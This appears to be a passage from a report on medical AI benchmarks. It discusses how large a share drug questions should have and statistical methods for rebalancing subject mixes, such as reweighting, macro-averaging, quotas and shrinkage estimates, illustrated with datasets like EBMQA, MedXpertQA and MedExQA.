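Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 questions are about routine doses, and a model gets 2% of them wrong, with a severity of 1. Their weight is 200 × 0.02 × 1 = 4. Suppose also that five of the 1,000 describe an emergency, and the model gets half of them wrong, with a severity of 5. Their weight is 5 × 0.5 × 5 = 12.5, about three times that of the routine-dose questions, although there are only a fortieth as many. These numbers are invented, but an error rate of one half is plausible. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases.

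Medicines are a large source of danger. In CSEDB, the Chinese safety benchmark, experts gave 51% of the severity weight to drug failures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines to simulated patients in 23 of 27 trials.

Diagnosis is another large source. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports error rates at clinics run by Penda, a Kenyan healthcare provider. Among clinicians working without AI, the main diagnosis was probably wrong in 26.5% of cases, a needed referral was missing in 14.5% and a needed escalation of care was missing in 11.1%. Many of these errors may have done no harm.

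Harm from bad drug advice and harm from wrong diagnoses overlap, so researchers can't simply add or compare the two totals. In 16 of Si and colleagues' 23 trials with bad drug advice, ChatGPT had made the right diagnosis. In the other seven, it got both the diagnosis and the medicine wrong, and a researcher could count the harm under either heading.

Harm to patients under human care is also an imperfect guide to harm from a model. An infection after surgery may be preventable, but a chatbot has little effect on it. A model may also make mistakes that doctors rarely make. This target therefore requires data on models' errors as well as on medicine, and it omits any danger that nobody has yet recorded.

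### How large a drug share can be justified

A benchmark has good reason to include many drug questions. Drug treatment accounts for about a third of clinicians' questions and three quarters of some psychiatric consultations. Bad drug advice can injure someone who follows it at home, with no doctor to catch the mistake. The answers are also comparatively easy to check. The Iowa doctors averaged 74 seconds on the prescribing questions they looked up, against 153 seconds for other topics.

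By this standard, some exam-based benchmarks have too few drug questions. If a test of a doctor's assistant followed the USMLE outlines, perhaps 9–16% of its questions would be about drugs, well short of 34%. The comparison of MedQA with clinical notes supports this, since it found that MedQA covers treatment too little.

Up to 65% of MediEval's samples are in treatment and drug relations, nearly twice the 34% that clinicians' questions would justify. Sampling PrimeKG's nine clinical relations uniformly would give 89%, more than even the psychiatry figure. An answer key is easier to trust when its answers are easy to check, but that doesn't make a subject more important. It may even be a reason to test other subjects more, since a doctor can quickly verify a dose but not a diagnosis.

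The psychiatric benchmark *MHGraphBench* has a drug share of 62%, compared with 75.7% in the psychiatry consultations. That share isn't excessive for a tool that advises family doctors on psychiatric treatment, but it would be far too high for a chatbot that talks to distressed people. Even for the family doctors' tool, the type of drug question is a poor match. About half of the drug consultations were about which drug to choose, while the largest group of questions in *MHGraphBench* concerns contraindications.

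Weighting subjects by frequency is a reasonable starting point for common questions, but it leaves too few questions on rare emergencies. A model would have to answer 59 critical-care questions without an error before we could be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 5%. If critical care stayed at 0.6% of the test, as in the Kenyan pool, the benchmark would need about 10,400 questions to include those 59.

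For a general doctor's assistant, the best-supported drug share is about a third. For a public chatbot, the Copilot data suggest a share nearer 10%, or higher if the builder weights questions by harm. The table compares the drug shares under each target. Its rows count different things, so small differences between them mean little. The table omits burden of disease because it ranks conditions and doesn't give a drug share by itself.

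| Target | Population and date | What the figure counts | Drug share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | USMLE Step 1's 11 disciplines, current outline | One discipline of 11 | 9% |
| Equal shares | MedMCQA's test set, 2022 | One label of 20 | 5% |
| Clinicians' questions | 103 Iowa family doctors, 1996–97 | Prescribing as the main topic | 19% |
| Clinicians' questions | Clinicians in 11 studies, up to May 2011 | Drug treatment | 34% |
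| Clinicians' questions | US doctors using OpenEvidence, June 2026 | Drug questions in a sample of 20 | 35% |
| Clinicians' questions | Primary-care providers consulting psychiatrists | Drug treatment | 76% |
| Patients' questions | Copilot users worldwide, January 2026 | Three topics on medicines and treatments | About 10% |
| Conditions seen | New urgent-care visits, 2026 study | Side effects and reactions as the diagnosis | 0.3% |
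| Preventable harm | CSEDB's expert committee, 2025 | Severity weight of drug failures, ignoring frequency | 51% |

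## Ways to rebalance a benchmark

A builder can move a benchmark towards a target mix of subjects by changing how researchers report or count existing answers, which can take an afternoon, or by changing the questions, which can take several years. Only new questions can test a subject that the benchmark leaves out.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 650 of them about drugs, and its builder wants drug questions to make up 20% of the total. A model that gets 90% of the drug questions and 70% of the others right would score 83% on the current mix and 74% on the target mix.

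### Reporting each subject separately

The easiest remedy is to publish each subject's score with its number of questions and margin of error. For this model, the scores are 90% ± 2.3 points on the 650 drug questions and 70% ± 4.8 points on the other 350. Readers can then calculate the score for whatever mix of subjects they prefer.

Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, report results this way for a test on the World Health Organization's guidelines for sick children. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% ranges, for the three strongest models they tested:

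| What the question asks for | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A symptom of a condition | 118 | 73.7 ± 7.8 | 78.0 ± 7.4 | 74.6 ± 7.8 |
| The condition behind a symptom | 118 | 80.5 ± 7.1 | 79.7 ± 7.2 | 81.4 ± 7.0 |
| Treatment | 130 | 68.5 ± 7.9 | 67.7 ± 7.9 | 63.9 ± 8.2 |
| Severity | 37 | 54.0 ± 15.3 | 54.0 ± 15.3 | 59.5 ± 15.1 |
| When to return for follow-up | 29 | 62.1 ± 16.6 | 51.7 ± 17.1 | 58.6 ± 16.9 |
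| All questions | 432 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 71.0 ± 4.3 |

The models look the same in the bottom row, which doesn't show that all three are better at naming a condition than at judging its severity. But GPT-5.2's true accuracy on follow-up could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 69%, so we can't tell from the table which model is best at follow-up.

If a model's accuracy is about 80%, a tester needs roughly 246 questions in each subject to narrow the 95% range to five points either side. MedMCQA's test set has 6,150 questions, but only nine of its named subjects have that many. With 20 subjects, about one of the 95% ranges should miss the true accuracy by chance, so a single odd result may be due to chance alone.

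Many testers don't publish uncertainty ranges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evaluation without any measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI, and asks whether people would ignore the ranges even if they had them. Leaderboards also need a single number to sort by, so someone will eventually combine the subject scores.

### Macro-averaging

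The simplest way to combine the subject scores is a macro-average, their plain mean, which requires only subject labels. In the example with 650 drug questions, the macro-average of the two groups is 80%, compared with a micro-average of 83%.

The weakness of a macro-average is that it gives a noisy score as much weight as a precise one. In the results from Lundin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tie at 72.0% when every question counts equally. If the five question types count equally instead, Claude scores 67.8%, o4-mini 67.6% and GPT-5.2 66.2%. GPT-5.2 drops to last place mainly because it got 15 of the 29 follow-up questions right, while Claude got 18 and o4-mini got 17.

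MedMCQA is a more extreme case. In a macro-average of its test set, each of the six psychiatry questions would count 200 times as much as a dental question. One lucky guess in psychiatry would raise the overall score by almost 0.9 points. Orthopaedics has no questions, so the tester has to leave it out of the average.

### Reweighting to a target mix

A macro-average is the right summary only if the target is equal shares. For any other target, the tester can give each question a weight:

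weight = target share / actual share

In the example, each drug question gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31 and each other question gets 0.80 / 0.35 ≈ 2.29. The score is the total weight of the correctly answered questions divided by the total weight of all the questions:

score = (585 × 0.31 + 245 × 2.29) / 1,000 ≈ 74%

This is the score for the target mix, and nobody had to run the model again. The cost is precision, because most of the score now rests on 350 questions. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted questions that would give about the same precision:

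effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= 1,000² / (650 × 0.308² + 350 × 2.286²)

≈ 1,000,000 / 1,890 ≈ 529

A score of 74% on 1,000 equally weighted questions has a margin of about plus or minus 2.7 points. With an effective size of 529, the margin is about 3.7 points. The formula is approximate because it assumes that answers are equally variable in every subject, but it is close enough for deciding whether a set of weights is usable.

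Deleting drug questions until they make up 20% of the set would leave only 437 questions, so reweighting wastes less data. Reweighting can also increase the share of drug questions. If a 1,000-question exam set has 12% drug questions and the target for a doctor's assistant is 34%, reweighting to that target gives an effective size of about 686.

The formula also applies to macro-averaging, which reduces the 5,468 questions with a named subject in MedMCQA's test set to an effective 1,327. Without psychiatry's six questions, the figure would be 3,076. A tester can limit this reduction by capping the largest weights, but then the score no longer matches the target.

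#### Errors that weights magnify

Weights magnify labelling errors too. Suppose the labeller files 65 of the 650 drug questions under other subjects. The tester, who sees 585 drug questions and 415 others, calculates weights to give drugs 20% of the score. The 65 misfiled questions get the high weight meant for scarce subjects, and the true drug share of the score is:

0.20 + 0.80 × (65 / 415) ≈ 33%

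The model's reweighted score is then 76.5% instead of 74%. Wrong answer keys also distort the score. With the correct labels, a wrong key on a non-drug question distorts it about seven times as much as one on a drug question, because the non-drug question has about seven times the weight.

Reweighting also assumes that a subject's few questions represent the whole subject. If a benchmark's only psychiatry questions are about lithium doses, giving them more weight makes lithium dosing affect the score more but still leaves topics such as psychosis and suicide risk untested.

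Researchers sometimes reweight by features other than subject. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites existing questions in the styles of different people. Some rewrites failed, and because the failure rate varied with difficulty, easy questions could have been overrepresented. The team grouped the questions by how well all the models did on the originals, then weighted each group by its share of the original dataset. A medical benchmark could use the same method after a filter removes more questions from some subjects than from others.

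#### A subject with no questions

No weight can help a subject with no questions. If the target gives psychiatry 10% and the benchmark has none, the formula divides by zero. The most a tester can do is state limits. If the model scores 80% on the other 90% of the target, its score on the full target lies somewhere between:

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 0% = 72%

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 100% = 82%

Spreading psychiatry's 10% weight over the other subjects would give a score of 80%, but that assumes the model does as well in psychiatry as in the other subjects.

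#### When reweighting changes nothing

Reweighting may also leave a ranking unchanged. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) applied three weightings to stored results for 15 older language models on all 57 subjects of MMLU: equal weight for each subject, equal weight for each question, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The 15 models ranked in the same order under all three, and the top model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, respectively.

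The top model beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no weighting of the subjects could have reversed their order. The three targets are also close to one another, as Hait points out. Cutting the share of drug questions from 65% to 20% is a much bigger change and could reorder the models.

### Sampling by quota

Someone building a new benchmark can avoid the loss of precision by drawing questions in the right proportions from the start. In a replay of the MMLU results, Hait measured how many questions it took to establish which of the top two models was better when every question in the full set counts equally. The median was 33,085 questions, each put to both models, when subjects were sampled equally, and 25,485, or 23% fewer, when they were sampled in proportion to their share of the full set.

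The builder can do better still by taking more questions where answers vary more and fewer where questions are expensive. The standard rule from survey statistics is:

number of questions ∝ target share × spread of the answers / √(cost per question)

For right-or-wrong questions, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the model's accuracy. Suppose two subjects have the same target share, and a model gets 50% right in one and 95% in the other. The harder subject should get about 2.3 times as many questions. If its questions cost four times as much to write, the ratio falls to about 1.15. The tester then has to weight the subject scores so that the overall score reflects the target shares. Accuracy by subject varies between models, so the best split of questions for one model won't be the best for another.

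#### Quotas for a knowledge graph

Someone building a benchmark from a knowledge graph has to cap drug questions as a group before setting a quota for each relation. Equal quotas for PrimeKG's nine clinical relations would produce 56% drug questions, because five of the nine concern drugs. For a 1,000-question set with a target of 20%, the cap would be 200 drug questions, or 40 from each of the five drug relations.

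The benchmark also needs a limit on the number of questions per drug, since a drug with hundreds of recorded interactions can otherwise appear many times. A limit of two would prevent that. A question about an interaction should count towards the limit for both drugs.

Quotas fail when the graph doesn't hold enough good material to fill them. *MHGraphBench* has only 82 triples linking psychiatric conditions to symptoms. A quota of 500 symptom questions would use each triple about six times, producing many near-copies that add little information. The builder might instead accept vague triples that the filters would normally reject, which would fill the quota but make the subject's score less reliable. Quotas can't produce any questions about surgery or talking therapy from PrimeKG.

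#### EBMQA

EBMQA shows how quotas work in practice. Its 105,222 questions come from a graph that the company Kahun built for its diagnostic software from more than 50,000 peer-reviewed publications. It shows that graph-based sets don't have to be full of drug questions. By subject type, 45,964 questions concern disorders, 30,152 symptoms and signs, 5,966 laboratory tests, 4,374 imaging or procedures, and 640 all other subjects. A few questions involve medicines, such as one on how oral contraceptives affect the risk of a blood clot in the brain.

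EBMQA is also unbalanced by question type, since about 70% of its questions ask how often people with a disorder have a particular finding.

The preprint, *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge*, lists the quotas for the 22,000 numerical questions that the team put to two models:

| Label | Categories | Questions from each |
|---|---|---|
| Subject type | 4 | 1,000 |
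| Medical discipline | 7 | 500 |
| How common the disorder is | 3 | 1,500 |
| Kind of question | 4 | 1,000 |
| Question length | 3 | 1,000 |
| Position of the right answer (low, middle or high range) | 3 | 1,000 |

The final sample was still uneven because each quota controlled only one label. A question drawn to fill the quota for heart disease also has a subject type, and nothing limited how many questions of each type were drawn this way. GPT-4 answered 7,440 questions on disorders but only 1,886 on laboratory tests. The most common kind of question still made up about 68% of those it answered, barely less than in the full set.

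To balance several labels at once, the team would have needed a quota for each combination of labels. Four subject types, seven disciplines and three frequency bands make 84 combinations, and some would be nearly empty, since the whole set has only 2,531 questions on the rarest disorders.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports 61.3% accuracy on the numerical questions for Claude 3 Opus and 56.7% for GPT-4. For each label, a model's best and worst categories were typically seven points apart. Cancer was Claude's best discipline, at 69%, and GPT-4's worst, at 53.5%. The two models scored almost the same on heart disease, so Claude would have led by 15 points on a test of only cancer questions but had little or no lead on a test of only heart disease questions.

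Part of Claude's lead came from declining to answer. Both models could choose "I do not know", and the accuracy figures exclude those replies. Claude chose it for 36% of the numerical questions and GPT-4 for under 4%. On the 13,867 questions that both answered, Claude's lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.7. Its advantage on cancer questions could be smaller than it looks for the same reason.

The seven-point gap is narrow compared with some exam results. Avnat cites a study by Katz and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 17% to 75% across disciplines, and suggests that EBMQA's range is narrower partly because all its questions use the same templates. If so, some of the differences between subjects in exam-based sets come from how each exam words its questions. Both models date from early 2024. Kahun paid for the EBMQA study and employs many of the researchers.

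### Building from a guideline

A clinical guideline is a more natural source for a general medical test than a drug database, because it covers what to look for, how urgent the problem is, what to do and when to check again. Lundin and colleagues built a graph from one such guideline, an 80-page handbook of flowcharts and checklists for illness in children under five.

A doctor with more than 15 years of clinical practice and training in paediatrics encoded the handbook's logic by hand, because software couldn't reliably extract it. Much of the logic lies in colour-coded paths and nested branches. The result has 31 conditions, 79 symptoms, 84 treatments, 15 follow-up schedules and four levels of severity, with over 300 links between them. A program visits each condition, follows its links, and turns them into questions with a random age and three wrong options.

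Lundin and colleagues say that the method guarantees three things:

- **Complete coverage.** The program can generate a question for every link in the graph, so no encoded part of the guideline goes untested.
- **Resistance to memorised wording.** Each run can use new ages, phrasings and wrong options, so a model can't rely on having seen the exact question in training. It may still have learned the guideline itself.
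- **Validity.** The right answers come from links that an expert wrote.

Complete coverage is valuable because it lets readers see which possible questions a test leaves out, which most benchmarks don't. But it extends only to what is in the guideline. A model could answer everything correctly without facing a question about an adult, a pregnancy or a depressed teenager. Each question also tests only one link, so a model might know each step of a child's care without being able to put the steps together.

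Covering the whole guideline doesn't ensure the right mix of questions either. Treatment accounts for 30% of the questions and severity for under 9%, because the guideline contains more treatments than levels of severity. Recognising a severe case may matter more than any other step, so anyone building a benchmark to test safety would still need weights or quotas. Drug questions make up at most 30% of the total, because some treatments, such as referring a child for tuberculosis assessment, are not drugs.

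Validity is the weakest of the three guarantees. One sample question asks what a 21-month-old with convulsions most likely has. The keyed answer is "Very Severe Disease", but the other options include "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease" and "Very Severe Febrile Disease with no Malaria Risk". A careful doctor could defend either of those. When the program chooses wrong options, it excludes only the keyed answer, so it can include other conditions with the same symptom. The doctor who built the graph was the only person who reviewed all 432 questions, and a mistake in the graph would spread to every question made from it.

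Wording also affected the scores. With one phrasing of the follow-up question, the five models had accuracies between 14% and 57%. Because there were only 29 follow-up questions, a low score caused by an awkward template can be mistaken for a gap in medical knowledge.

Updating such a test takes little work, since the doctor changes a link and the program rewrites the questions. The World Health Organization has similar flowcharts for malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and maternal health, but extending the test to them would take much more work because each would need its own expert.

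### Writing or collecting new questions

When no existing source covers a subject, somebody has to write or find the questions. The table shows what that means for the benchmark with 650 drug questions and 350 others, if the builder wants 20% drugs:

| Method | New questions | Final size | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete surplus drug questions | 0 | 437 | 437 |
| Reweight | 0 | 1,000 | 529 |
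| Replace 450 drug questions | 450 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep every drug question and add others | 2,250 | 3,250 | 3,250 |

Writing 2,250 questions at an hour each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Replacing 450 drug questions would take much less time, and the remaining 200 would still measure drug knowledge reasonably well.

#### MedXpertQA

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* to cover specialist fields that licensing exams cover only lightly. They combined questions from the exams of 17 of the 25 US specialty boards with questions from two general licensing exams and several sources with medical images. They collected 37,543 questions and kept 4,460, of which 2,455 are text only.

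Filtering for difficulty caused almost all of the loss. It removed 32,806 questions, including any that at least one of several weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. Removing near-duplicates eliminated another 54, and review by licensed doctors eliminated 223. The doctors corrected most of the faulty questions instead of discarding them.

Language models also reworded the questions and added wrong options, bringing the text questions up to ten choices each. This made the questions less likely to match anything in a model's training data, but it gave the doctors more to check.

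Using 17 boards guarantees variety in the questions the team collected, but not in those left after the difficulty filter, which may have removed far more from some specialties than from others. Even if all the text questions came from the boards and were spread evenly, each specialty would have about 144, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about eight points. The set includes no exams from the other eight boards.

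Results by subject don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. GPT-4o did comparatively badly on MedXpertQA's cardiovascular questions, whereas the older GPT-4 did best on that subject in EBMQA. The models and the questions both differ, so neither result is enough to judge how well this family of models answers cardiology questions in general.

#### MedExQA

MedExQA fills gaps outside the medical specialties. Its questions, which come from free online mock tests and practice exams, supplied the five neglected fields in the study of confidence signals by Testoni and Calixto. The test sets differ in size:

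| Profession | Questions | DeepSeek-R1-70B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 90.4% |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 85.6% |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 87.7% |
| Speech and language pathology | 130 | 31.0% |
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 93.2% |

Laboratory science makes up 40% of the questions, so the set is also imbalanced, though it was made to correct an imbalance. DeepSeek scores about 81% with every question weighted equally and 78% with every profession weighted equally.

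Filling gaps with whatever questions are available risks adding faulty ones. All ten models scored close to chance on the 130 speech and language questions, which may mean the answer key is wrong. If so, weighting each profession equally would let those questions lower a model's score by about 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. Questions in a neglected field need more review than those in a well-covered subject, because there are few existing questions to compare them with and probably few people checking them.

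### Estimating a general ability

Researchers can also combine results from many studies and use a statistical model to estimate how good each language model is overall. This requires no new questions but a great deal of reading. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) started with 19,322 papers and found 168 usable studies, which contained 702 results for 85 language models on 195 clinical tasks.

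Most studies test only a few models, an average of 3.6 per task, so simply averaging each model's scores would favour those that happened to get easy tasks. Kim and Yoon used a hierarchical Bayesian model to correct for this. It treats each result as a sum:

predicted score = the model's ability + effect of the task type + effect of the question source + effect of the marking method

The analysis assumes that the models' abilities come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a model with only a few results stays close to the average until there is enough evidence to move it away. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked highest, often above the average for doctors, but the studies stop in January 2025 and those models are now old.

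The sum has no term for medical subject. Kim and Yoon left it out because the studies categorised subjects inconsistently and its effect on scores was unclear. The method therefore assumes that a model's ability is the same in psychiatry as in cardiology. Subtracting one model's predicted score from another's on the same task cancels every term except the two abilities, so the method ranks the models the same way in every subject.

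Their own data cast doubt on that assumption. They also measured how well MedQA scores predicted the ranking of the models on clinical tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for orthopaedics and procedures, based on only nine tasks, and 0.38 for general internal medicine, based on only 22. Some of the difference could come from the kinds of task involved. Still, a single ability seems to describe models better in some fields than in others.

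A better version would give each model its own adjustment for each subject, and pull that adjustment towards zero when there is little evidence:

subject estimate = overall accuracy + k × (subject accuracy − overall accuracy)

k = n / (n + s²/t²)

Here *n* is the number of questions in the subject, *s* is the spread of single answers and *t* is how much subjects typically differ in accuracy. Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 85%, so *s* is about 0.36, and subjects typically differ by five points, so *t* is 0.05. If the model gets three of six psychiatry questions right, *k* is about 0.11 and the estimate for psychiatry is 81%. If it gets 300 of 600 right, *k* is 0.92 and the estimate is 53%.

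This reduces the noise in a macro-average by limiting how much a handful of questions can change the result. But it can also hide a real weakness when there are few questions. With no psychiatry questions, *k* is zero and the estimate is exactly 85%, the model's overall accuracy. That figure is a guess that psychiatry resembles the other subjects, so it should be reported with a wide range. Such a guess can be far off, as in the safety results for Qwen3-235B, which scored 17 points lower on suicide risk than on drugs.

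### Keeping scores comparable

Changing a benchmark's mix of questions means that new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. If a model scored 83% last year and scores 74% after reweighting, it hasn't become worse, but someone reading a chart of results over time could easily think it had.

Researchers can make old and new scores comparable again if they have kept the older results for each subject. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. After its researchers corrected errors in Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, they recalculated the old totals from the recorded accuracy for each family of puzzles, using the corrected set's mix. They call the comparison approximate because they left out crosswords and did not rerun the older models on the corrected puzzles. The recalculation accounted for the change in mix, but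 not for any change in the puzzles themselves.

The same repair is harder for MedQA, because its questions have no subject labels and a published result is often just one percentage. To recalculate an old score for a new target, a tester would need each model's answer to every question and a new set of labels. This works only if the benchmark contains some questions in each of the target's subjects.
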